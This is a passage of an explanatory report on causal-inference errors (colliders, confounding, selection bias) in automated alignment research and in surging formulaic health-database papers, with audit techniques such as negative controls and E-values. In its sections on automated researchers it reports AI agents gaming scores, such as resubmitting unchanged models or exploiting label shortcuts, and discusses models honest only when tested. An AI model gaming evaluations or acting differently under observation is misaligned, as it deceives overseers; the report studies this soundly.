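An agent that analyses only the 500 answers that passed will find that 64% of the clear ones are accurate (225 of 350), compared with 83% of the unclear ones (125 of 150). It might conclude that training a model to write clearly makes it less accurate. The graph is

clarity → passes the filter ← accuracy,

and the agent has conditioned on the collider.

Randomisation would not have prevented this error. If the agent had tossed a coin to decide which answers the model should write clearly, and the model had always complied, the table would look the same. The safeguard is to score every answer, or a random sample of them, before the filter runs. This is easier than in the hospital example because the agent produced the rejected answers itself and only has to keep them.

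*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers want to know whether a model's written reasoning actually produces its answer. They alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as it should, but some analyse only questions that the model first answered correctly. A model can answer correctly by relying on its reasoning or by using a shortcut, such as remembering the answer:

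relies on reasoning → correct answer ← has a shortcut.

Among correct answers, two factors that each make a correct answer more likely can appear negatively correlated even if they are unrelated. Correct answers also come more often from easy questions, where altering the model's reasoning may have a different effect. If researchers select the correct answers and then randomise the alteration, they get a valid estimate of its effect on those answers, but not on the model's behaviour in general. Testing the wrong answers too, and comparing questions of similar difficulty, would address both problems.

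### Only the runs that finished

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) gives a real example of selection by crashing. It tested an autonomous research system on ten topics, removing one component at a time. Without the component that repairs failed code, the system completed six topics instead of ten, and those six were disproportionately easy.

To see what this can do to a comparison, suppose six topics are easy and four are hard, and that the system's papers score 8 on easy topics and 5 on hard ones, with or without the repair component. The full system averages 6.8. The system without repair finishes only the easy topics and averages 8, so removing a useful component seems to improve the papers by 1.2 points. The graph is

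repair component → run finishes ← difficulty → quality.

The two systems tie at 8 on the six topics that both completed. This comparison is correct but doesn't cover hard topics, so an agent should also report how many runs failed under each condition. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compared statistical methods over 1,470 experiments, reported failures in this way. Because some methods regularly ran out of time or memory, the researchers also repeated their analysis using only the datasets on which every method had finished. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends writing down the rule for excluding a run before seeing any results.

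Crashes sometimes leave a group with no valid runs to compare. In one experiment in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), 151 of 240 AI-run training trials crashed, and the agents working without a memory of earlier trials produced no valid run in 120 attempts. The researchers could not confirm that both groups had started from the same state or rule out an equipment fault, so they did not conclude that memory prevents crashes.

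Monitors create the same problem when researchers study only the transcripts they flag. Suppose 10% of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, 20% mention the rules, and the two are unrelated. A monitor flags every transcript with either feature. Among the 280 flagged transcripts, 10% of those that mention the rules contain cheating (20 of 200), compared with all 80 of the others. Mentioning the rules seems to prevent cheating almost completely, but only because

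mentions the rules → flagged ← cheats.

The control is to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts as well.

### Agents that train strong models with weak ones

In the best-known automated alignment project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem. They had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied optimizers.) The score was the "performance gap recovered":

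PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with true labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the weak teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels were right 80% of the time, a student that was right 70% of the time would score 0.5.

The agents scored 0.97 in five days on data about which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. This comparison does not isolate research skill. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, more than two people could work in a week, and they could invent new methods. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next. The gap is still useful evidence about what $18,000 of automated work can produce.

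The main causal claim was that the new training methods improve the student. The researchers tested it by applying two of the methods to maths and coding tasks, allowing new settings but no new components. The best method worked on both. The other relied on the strong model's own first guesses, and it worked on maths but failed on code, where those guesses were much worse. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise, though they suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

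Wen and colleagues also claimed that giving each agent a different research direction speeds up progress. Their evidence came from one team of nine agents per condition. Agents on a team shared their findings, so each condition effectively had a sample size of one.

The agents' shortcuts show how researchers can attribute a real improvement in score to the wrong cause. In the coding data, an agent grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. Authorship affects both a solution's style and its correctness, so style predicts the label without the weak teacher. Crediting such a score to better use of weak supervision would therefore be a mistake. The usual check, testing on data meant to differ from the training data, would not have caught it, because methods built on such patterns also worked on that data. The researchers therefore ran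 the main search on the chat data only.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task. For each of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), five agents searched for a training method to reduce it in a small open model. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed, averaged over several benchmarks so that success on one could not hide failure on another.

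The results held up fairly well. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers used this hidden benchmark to choose a method for further testing, then tested the chosen methods separately with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations. The chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison. Running a separate test after selection matters because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, so its score in the search was probably inflated.

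The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The project also contains a clear case of confounding that its authors caught. More complex methods scored higher, which might suggest that complexity helps. But agents proposed more complex methods later in the search, when they had also learned more about what worked:

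complexity ← stage of the search → score.

Among methods from the same stage, the correlation weakened or reversed.

The evidence about what made the system work is thinner. Removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run. The two starting scores differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect, and either different settings or ordinary variation between runs might explain that difference. Chen and colleagues call these results only suggestive.

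They also looked for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. A monitor scanned all 1,601 trajectories, and Claude Opus 4.8 read the flagged ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4% of the total). If the monitor had caught only 60% of the cheating, the true count would be about 65 (4%). Neither figure is a rate of causal errors, since an agent can follow every rule and still misread its results.

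### TasteVal and the efficient use of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, models and humans described experiments in words. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments, so differences in coding skill could not confound the comparison. Everyone had 40 hours on one processor. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task, and the best attempt among them was the human baseline for that task.

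Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a given score, a model with that multiplier would need about 17. Each run cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

This shows that Opus 5.5 can find better-performing solutions with less experimentation, but not that it knows why they perform better. If a model changes the training data and the learning rate together and the score rises, TasteVal gives full credit even if the model attributes the gain to the wrong change. Agents in the simulated greenhouse and similar systems often found repairs they couldn't explain, and nobody has measured how often that happens on TasteVal.

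The transcripts give some reason for concern, because Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed and bundled several training runs into one experiment. People typically changed one thing at a time, and those who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any one-off gain smaller than that. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of half a point, about one useless change in four will appear to gain at least half a point in a single comparison. An agent can still end up with a good model this way, because useless changes often do little harm, but its list of what helped will be unreliable.

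The tasks also had fast, low-noise scoring, which is uncommon in research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with had seen the scores. When the scoring method was hidden, both models usually built their own test sets, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the real score poorly.

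### Do cheap experiments make these errors rarer?

For a narrow claim such as "this change raised this score on these tasks", confounding should be less common in AI experiments than in observational medicine, provided that the baseline gets equal tuning. An agent can assign the training method itself, whereas an unrecorded trait of patients can affect which treatment they get. The agent can also repeat a doubtful result overnight, keep every output and log every crash. Chen's team could check its methods on new benchmarks and larger models within the same project, while the hormone researchers waited years for a trial.

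*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the opposing case, which concerns what the score means. It argues that researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced model would behave safely when it matters, so they have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and judge how relevant the results are. People are bad at some of these judgements. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss, so repeated review might not help much.

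Papers could also share errors, because agents built on the same model are likely to share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%.

This is an argument rather than a measurement, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. But part of the argument holds no matter how easy experiments become to run. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that different underlying objectives can produce identical outputs during training and very different behaviour elsewhere. Repeating the same test can't solve this identification problem, because a model that is honest and one that is honest only when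 tested would both pass every time.

Work on models' internals has a similar limit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that switching off a component shows its average effect on a chosen measure over a set of prompts. Observing that the component is active during deception shows only an association. An agent can easily run the intervention, but it has to recognise that its claim needs one.

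Experts also disagree about what good safety research looks like. Anthropic built 92 pairs of research proposals labelled with experienced researchers' preferences, and estimates that other human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. In the two six-day projects by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the weaknesses.

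Cheap experiments therefore probably reduce errors about whether a change affected a score, but do much less to reduce errors about why it did or whether the model became safer. No published study appears to have counted confounding, collider and selection errors in automated alignment research, so the size of either effect is unknown. *Tampered ML* (2026) has the most relevant material, pairing each of 1,858 machine-learning experiment designs with a copy containing a deliberate methodological flaw. However, it tests whether models can pick the sound design, not how often they would propose the flawed one.

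## Signs of these errors in the published literature

Since about 2021, health journals have published a surge of formulaic papers based on public datasets. Outsiders can check some of these papers closely for confounding and selection, because anyone can download the same data. AI's role is much harder to determine, because a published paper seldom includes information about who or what chose the analysis.

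### Papers from one health survey

The best-documented case involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. The target for each two-year round is around 10,000 new participants, and the latest round covers more than 700 variables. Free software packages fetch the data automatically.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two indexes of research papers for titles that contained "NHANES", a word such as "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". (A cross-sectional study measures everything at one point in time.) They kept the 341 papers from January 2014 to 9 October 2024 that linked a single predictor to a health condition and reported a statistically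 significant result.

| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020 | 25 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The number of papers found rose from 4 or 5 a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in just over nine months. The search was narrow and probably missed many similar papers. It also left out papers that found nothing, so the 341 papers can't show how often such analyses fail.

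### One predictor at a time

Depression was the condition studied most often, with 28 papers that each linked it to a single predictor, such as blood cadmium, muscle mass, poor dental health or vitamin C intake. These papers typically adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex, smoking and education. But each left out most of the other proposed predictors, some of which could be confounders.

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, for example, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. Other researchers had analyzed the survey more thoroughly and found that the link disappeared once they adjusted for diet quality and food security (reliable access to enough food).

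Suppose, as an invented example, that vitamin D has no effect on depression and that 3,000 of 10,000 people lack secure access to food. Of those 3,000, half have low vitamin D and 20% are depressed. Among the other 7,000, 20% have low vitamin D and 5% are depressed. Overall, 12.8% of people with low vitamin D are depressed (370 of 2,900), compared with 8.2% of the rest (580 of 7,100). Adjusting for age and sex won't remove the gap if food insecurity is equally common in every age group and both sexes.

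Suchak and colleagues checked for a different problem, which is that 28 separate papers amount to at least 28 tests. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It sorts n results from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last one, in position k, for which

p ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ (n × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

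For 28 results, c is about 3.93. The 13th result was the last to meet its limit, with a p-value of 0.002 against a limit of 0.0059. That result and all those before it pass, so 13 of the 28 findings survived.

That number depends heavily on the choice of correction. The factor c guards against any pattern of correlation among the tests. Under the more common Benjamini–Hochberg method, which leaves c out, all 28 findings would have passed, because the largest p-value was 0.044 and the limit for the last result would have been 0.05. But the 28 findings include only published results, and including analyses that researchers ran but never published would have made the limits stricter.

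Neither method detects confounding. In the invented example, the association between vitamin D and depression is real, and its p-value is below one in a billion, so it would survive any reasonable correction. So although the 13 surviving findings are unlikely to be flukes, some could be entirely due to confounding.

### Missing years and missing people

Suchak's team also compared the survey years used with the years available in 14 papers on an inflammation index calculated from blood-cell counts. They judged that ten papers had used only part of the data, though the dates they list suggest 11. Two of the papers linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020.

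An analyst who can choose which years to include has many chances of a false positive. Ten survey rounds contain 55 unbroken runs of years, and varying the age range or analysing men and women separately adds more options.

There are innocent explanations too. The survey doesn't ask every question in every round, and the pandemic cut short the 2019–2020 round, which gives researchers a reason to stop at 2018. The most common choices among the 341 papers were 2007 to 2018 and 2005 to 2018. Researchers copying a template would produce that pattern, whereas separate searches for a significant result would probably produce more varied dates.

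Leaving out survey years mainly creates a risk of result selection. A person's blood-cell count and diabetes don't determine the year of the survey, so the year is not a collider. Leaving out people can be worse because it can condition the analysis on a collider. This happens if poor diet and depression both make people more likely to skip the blood test and the analysis includes only those with complete results. Many of the papers reported on particular age ranges or on one sex, and Suchak and colleagues could not tell which authors had picked these groups after seeing the results.

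### The same pattern in other databases

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for similar surges across 36 health databases. They extended each database's 2014–2022 trend and compared the forecast with the number of papers in 2025. Nine databases exceeded the forecast's 95% range. Together they accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. The team did not review the papers individually, so the excess is not a count of flawed studies.

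One of the nine, FAERS, has a selection problem built in. It collects voluntary reports of suspected side effects for the US Food and Drug Administration. Suppose 100 users of each of two drugs have a heart problem, 1,000 users of each have some other problem, and neither drug affects the heart. Doctors normally report 5% of problems, but after news coverage of the first drug they report 20% of its users' heart problems. The database then holds 20 heart reports and 50 others for the first drug, and 5 and 50 for the second, so the odds that a report concerns the heart are four times as high for the first drug. The graph is

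drug → report ← heart problem,

and every analysis of the database conditions on the report. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) lists papers that used FAERS to look for links between suicide and insomnia drugs, ketamine or GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Publicity could easily affect reporting there. One journal, *Frontiers in Pharmacology*, published about 30 FAERS studies in 2023 and more than 120 in 2024.

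Formulaic papers don't always contain causal errors. *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, reports that the number of papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. In a random sample of 40, all used the same statistical method and software, and their limitations sections were nearly identical despite having different authors. But many CDC WONDER papers only describe how death rates changed over time, so they can be unoriginal and still correct.

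Repetition makes causal errors more influential. Maupin and colleagues counted 411 NHANES papers, published between January 2021 and July 2025, that shared a predictor, an outcome and a national population with at least one other. They covered 156 pairings, so 255 papers came after the first on their topic. Papers on the same pairing don't independently confirm one another, because they share the survey's confounders and often many of its participants. If a meta-analysis treated six studies of the same people as independent, its confidence interval would shrink by a factor of about 2.4 without any new information. Readers also seem to notice the weaker papers more. The three simple vitamin D papers had 30 citations between them, and the thorough analysis had 2.

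### How journals responded

The publisher Frontiers now requires such papers to include new experiments or data from the authors' own institutions. Its statement *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025) reports that it had rejected 1,382 NHANES submissions since May 2025 and, since July 2024, 5,513 studies that used Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited gene variants as instruments. The publisher PLOS tightened its standards for the research question and the age of the dataset. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) quotes the editor of its journal *PLOS ONE*, who said the rejection rate for such papers rose from 40% to 94%. Ide and Nakayama worry that journals will reject honest exploratory work and mistake inexperience for bad intent.

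Requiring a second dataset should help filter out chance findings. It will do less against confounding, because food insecurity would probably link low vitamin D to depression in another survey too. The new rules also complicate later audits, because a fall in the number of these papers may reflect stricter editors rather than a change in how people or AI systems analyse data.

### Wrong analysis and wrong wording

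A paper can overstate what a sound analysis shows, or describe a confounded analysis in careful words. In the invented example, "low vitamin D is associated with depression" is true and "low vitamin D causes depression" is false. Changing "causes" to "is associated with" corrects the sentence but leaves the analysis confounded. All 341 NHANES papers had a word like "association" or "correlation" in the title, so an auditor who searched titles for causal verbs would have passed most of them.

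The most detailed evidence on wording comes from a study by Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (October 2026). They used language models to classify 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles and found causal language in the titles or abstracts of 46%. The annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), which reprints the study's abstract. Much of that rise must have come before chatbots existed.

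The team then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1,105 American graduates summarise real abstracts in several versions. Silicon Canals reports how often the summaries made causal claims.

| Version of the abstract | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 99.3% | 71.3% |
| Reworded to claim only an association | 89.8% | 49.6% |
| Original plus a note that the design can't establish cause | 41.7% | 64.2% |
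| Original plus the note and feedback labelled as AI | 30.3% | 59.4% |

The paper cautions that the two experiments answer different questions, so the table doesn't rank the model against people. But GPT-4.1 clearly responded more to an explicit warning than to careful wording. When an abstract claimed only an association, the model usually added the causal claim itself.

A second experiment tested the effect of the prompt by having five models summarise 100 articles each. When the prompt asked for plain language or for the real-world significance, all five made more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts had. A prompt that asked for caution reduced causal language in every model except GPT-4.1, and the average rate under that prompt was 5.0%. Models also exaggerate by generalising. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that the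 odds of containing a generalised conclusion were about twice as high for AI summaries as for the original abstracts.

All of these figures concern errors of wording, because none of the models in these experiments chose an adjustment set or analysed any data. An agent that writes up its own results could make errors in both the analysis and the wording, so an audit should record the two separately. The auditor also has to read the full text of each paper, not just the abstract. Of the 25 articles with purely descriptive abstracts that Isch's team examined, 11 made an unhedged causal claim somewhere in the full text.

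### AI-assisted writing is now the norm

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 77% of open-access biomedical papers from 2025, and 89% of those from December, show signs of AI-assisted writing. The study searched nearly 1.2 million papers for 379 words that became unusually common after chatbots spread, such as "delves" and "potential".

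The method works on a whole body of papers. Let q be the share of papers that contain a given word, h the share that would contain it without AI (projected from the trend in 2018 to 2022), a the share among AI-assisted papers, and β the share of papers that are AI-assisted. Then

q = (1 − β) × h + β × a, so β = (q − h) ÷ (a − h).

Nobody can observe a directly, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h) ÷ (1 − h). The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts from December 2025, compared with an expected 33%, so at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts had AI help. Repeating the calculation with sets of words large enough that nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one brings the lower bound close to the true share. The main assumption is that people's own vocabulary would have continued along its earlier trend, but people may have picked up words that chatbots use often,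 or started to avoid them.

The estimate doesn't measure who chose the analysis. It would count a paper if an epidemiologist designed the study alone and asked a chatbot to improve the English, but it might miss one if an agent chose every variable and a person then rewrote the text. Much of the use looks like language help. The 2025 estimate was 37% for mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest of the world. Among random passages of equal length from December 2025, 68% of those from discussion sections showed signs of AI, compared with 32% from methods sections. Even AI wording in a methods section shows only that a model helped to describe the method.

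AI-assisted writing is so common that most flawed papers will show signs of it, whether or not AI caused the flaws. Suppose 89% of papers have AI-assisted text and 70% have a possible design bias, the rate that Yaacoub and colleagues found in drug studies from before ChatGPT. Then at least 59% of papers must have both, even if the two are unrelated.

### Did AI cause the surge?

AI could certainly have helped. Maupin and colleagues used chatbots to rewrite three published NHANES papers, spending about two hours on each, and none of the rewrites matched any single source closely enough to trigger a standard plagiarism warning. This shows how easily someone could mass-produce such papers, but it doesn't tell us how many people did.

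The yearly growth rates are weaker evidence of AI's role than the totals. ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to affect more than a few of that year's papers, yet the number of papers in Suchak's search had already tripled between 2021 and 2022. It grew 2.5-fold in 2023 and, if the pace of the first nine months held, tripled again in 2024. The growth rate was about the same before and after ChatGPT's release. The early counts are small, though, and growth might have slowed without AI.

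Differences between databases also suggest causes besides chatbots. Researchers could use the same chatbots on any database, but 22 of the 31 that Spick and colleagues could analyse stayed within their forecasts. The surges also began at different times, in 2023 for NHANES and in 2024 for FAERS. Easy access to the data probably matters, since eight of the nine affected databases are at least partly open.

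Incentives differ between places as well. Authors with Chinese affiliations led 2 of the 25 NHANES papers from 2014 to 2020 and 292 of the 316 after that. Much of the growth in CDC WONDER papers involved authors in Pakistan, and Maupin's team suspects that junior doctors wanted publications to help them win training posts. Career pressure could lead people both to use AI and to write formulaic papers:

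AI use ← pressure to publish → formulaic papers.

Some authors may have bought their papers from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts. In their study of redundant papers, Maupin and colleagues say they see no other plausible explanation for the overall surge. That seems too strong, because they also acknowledge they can't tell paper mills from researchers who use AI to work outside their own field.

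Invented references are easier to trace to AI than causal errors are. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found more non-existent citations in subfields with more AI-assisted writing (correlation 0.44), and anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Causal errors can't be checked this way, and reviewers found many of them in papers written before chatbots.

None of these studies measured whether the flaw rate rose with the number of papers. In the depression list, all four papers published before 2023 survived the correction for multiple tests, compared with 9 of the 24 published later. This weakly suggests that the rate rose, but four papers are far too few to settle the question, and nobody planned the comparison before seeing the results. Reviewers could test it by applying one checklist to random samples of papers from before and after 2022. To find out whether an AI chose the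 analyses, they would also need each paper's code and chat logs, which journals seldom publish.

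## How an audit detects these errors, and how many it misses

An audit of a causal claim begins with the research question and ends with tests of the result, as in this invented example. An AI agent has the health records of 100,000 people over 65 and must find out whether a sleeping pill causes hip fractures. The agent's paper compares 10,000 people who took the pill with 10,000 who didn't. Within a year, 400 users (4%) and 200 non-users (2%) broke a hip, a risk ratio of 2. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all the groups have the same mix of ages and sexes.

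### The trial behind the question

The auditor first writes a protocol for the randomised trial that would answer the research question. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) lists what such a protocol defines: who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts, how it proceeds, which outcome to measure, which effect to estimate and which variables to adjust for.

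Here the trial would enrol people over 65 who sleep badly and haven't recently taken the sleeping pill. It would assign half of them to start it and count hip fractures over the next year. The agent's analysis matches this trial on timing, because it starts follow-up at the first prescription for users and at a comparable date for everyone else, which rules out immortal time bias. It doesn't match on eligibility, because its comparison group includes people who sleep well, and no trial would give them sleeping pills.

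### The graph and the adjustment set

Next the auditor draws the causal graph, preferably before looking at the agent's list of controls, since a plausible list is easy to accept. Insomnia leads people to take the pill, and it also gets them out of bed in the dark, where they fall:

pill ← insomnia → fracture.

This back door is open because the agent did not adjust for insomnia. Frailty probably opens another, but nobody recorded frailty, so the auditor notes it for the tests at the end.

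The auditor also looks for bad controls. The agent's paper also reports a "fully adjusted" risk ratio of 1.3, which is adjusted for dizziness during the year. Dizziness is one way the pill could cause falls, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect. The auditor should set this figure aside even though it looks more careful than the main result.

### Who entered and who left

The records contain 20,000 people who started the pill and 80,000 who didn't, but the analysis has only 10,000 of each. To find out why, the auditor counts the rows before and after every line of code that removes any. One line drops everyone without a bone-density scan. People on the pill see a doctor more often, for repeat prescriptions, and people who break a hip often get a scan afterwards:

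pill → scan ← fracture.

The scan is a collider, and the agent has conditioned on it. The full records look like this:

| | People | Broke a hip | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pill (all had insomnia) | 20,000 | 600 | 3% |
| No pill, insomnia | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
| No pill, slept well | 60,000 | 400 | 0.67% |

When the missing people are included, 3% of users and 1% of all non-users broke a hip, so the risk ratio is 3. Comparing users only with non-users who also had insomnia lowers it to 1.5. The agent's two errors had partly cancelled each other out. An auditor who corrected only the selection error would have moved the estimate from 2 to 3, further from the best available answer of 1.5.

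### The paper, the code and the other runs

The auditor then reruns the code, checks that it produces the published numbers, and compares each step with the methods section. A sentence such as "we included all eligible patients" would be false here, and the auditor could discover that only by reading the code.

The log lists the analyses that never reached the paper. Suppose the agent also looked at wrist fractures and at falls in general, found no clear link with the pill, and left both out. That is result selection. The missing results are also evidence about the cause, because a pill that makes people unsteady should probably lead to more falls of every kind. (Logs and code also made the AI auditor in Luo's test much more accurate, though for other flaws.)

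### What ROBINS-I and STROBE add

Reviewers of medical evidence already have checklists for most of these steps. One is ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions), which they use to judge one result from one study. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* lists its seven domains: confounding, selection of participants, classification of treatments, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, the reviewer answers "signalling questions" about the study, then judges the risk of bias.

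The current edition of ROBINS-I is Version 2, for studies that follow people over time. The ROBINS-I V2 development group (2024) launched it on 22 November 2024 and expected to refine it in response to feedback. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* dates the release to 2025. Version 2 has algorithms that turn the answers into a proposed judgement. It also has questions about immortal time, which the 2016 original lacked, and one about whether the researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance.

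STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) is a 2007 checklist of 22 items that a paper should report. A badly confounded analysis can satisfy every item if it is described clearly.

| Step of the audit | ROBINS-I, Version 2 | STROBE |
|---|---|---|
| Trial behind the question | Which effect is of interest, such as that of starting treatment or of staying on it | Objectives, design and eligibility |
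| Graph and adjustment set | Uncontrolled confounding; adjustment for consequences of treatment | Potential confounders, and the reasons for adjusting for them |
| Who entered and left | Selection, immortal time and missing data | Number of people at each stage, with reasons for leaving |
| Code and other runs | Selection of the reported result | Other analyses the researchers ran |

A reviewer using ROBINS-I would probably put the scan rule under missing data, although it is a collider error. This is another reason to record which variable the analysis conditioned on. Neither checklist requires a reviewer to open the code or the logs. That omission matters more for AI research than for human research, because an agent can run hundreds of analyses before it writes anything.

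### Negative controls

After the corrections, the sleeping pill still has a risk ratio of 1.5 for fractures, which frailty might explain. A negative control, usually an outcome that the treatment can't affect but that shares its confounders, can help test this. Frail people get more skin infections as well as more fractures, and a sleeping pill has no obvious way to cause skin infections. If users with insomnia have 1.4 times as many skin infections as non-users with insomnia, the two groups must differ in some way besides the pill, and the 1.5 becomes hard to trust.

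Equal infection rates would be reassuring about frailty but would not test for confounding by poor eyesight, which causes falls and not infections. The test can also raise a false alarm if the pill affects the control outcome by some route nobody considered. An agent can check fifty control outcomes in a few minutes, and at the 5% threshold two or three of them should look significant by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the controls before seeing any results.

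### Predictions the graph makes

A causal graph implies that some variables are unrelated once others are held fixed, and data can contradict this. Suppose some clinics prescribe the pill freely and others sparingly, for reasons that have nothing to do with their patients' health. If insomnia is the only common cause of pill use and fractures, then users with insomnia should break hips equally often whichever kind of clinic they attend. But if doctors also take frailty into account, the sparing clinics may keep the pill for their frailest patients, and their users will have more fractures. The pill is a collider here,

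clinic's habit → pill ← frailty → fracture,

and the auditor deliberately conditions on it to reveal a confounder that nobody recorded.

A difference between the clinics would mean that the graph is wrong somewhere, but it wouldn't show where. The clinics might simply serve different neighbourhoods. Finding no difference wouldn't confirm the graph either, because other graphs make the same predictions. Two graphs imply the same independences if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unlinked causes. *CausalSmith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) includes a computer-checked proof of this theorem in its library of results about causal inference. In the drug-and-age example, every variable had a direct link to every other, so the graph implied no independences for an auditor to test.

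### Simulated data with a planted effect

The auditor can test the agent's program by running it on simulated patients. If the simulated pill multiplies the risk of fracture by 1.5, the program should return about 1.5. If the simulation also includes scans after fractures, the program will return the wrong number, because it drops everyone without a scan. A second simulation, in which the pill does nothing, shows whether the program reports effects that don't exist.

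The weakness of this test is that whoever writes the simulation decides what can go wrong in it. An agent that didn't think of frailty will simulate patients without it, and its program will pass. Someone other than the agent should choose the flaws to simulate, ideally from a list of errors that human researchers have made in the same field.

### The E-value

An auditor may also want to know how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value for this purpose in 2017. Suppose a confounder is *a* times as common among users as among non-users and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. The most it can inflate a risk ratio is by a factor of

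a × b ÷ (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the strength at which a confounder with two equal links could produce the whole observed risk ratio, RR. Setting a = b = E gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The E-value for the agent's published risk ratio of 2 is 2 + √2 = 3.41. To explain away that ratio, a confounder would need to be at least 3.41 times as common among users and to multiply the risk of fracture by at least 3.41. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger. Insomnia, for example, only triples the risk but is four times as common among users (100% against 25%). The formula gives a factor of 4 × 3 ÷ 6 = 2, and the risk ratio fell by that factor, from 3 to 1.5, when the auditor took insomnia into account. The E-value is 2.37 for the remaining 1.5 and 1.98 for the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 1.32.

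These numbers don't show whether such a confounder exists. When doctors gave a drug mostly to young patients, the pooled recovery rates were 70% with the drug and 50% without it, a ratio of 1.4, which gives an E-value of 2.15. Age exceeded that value on both counts, because young patients were four times as common among the treated and at least 2.25 times as likely to recover.

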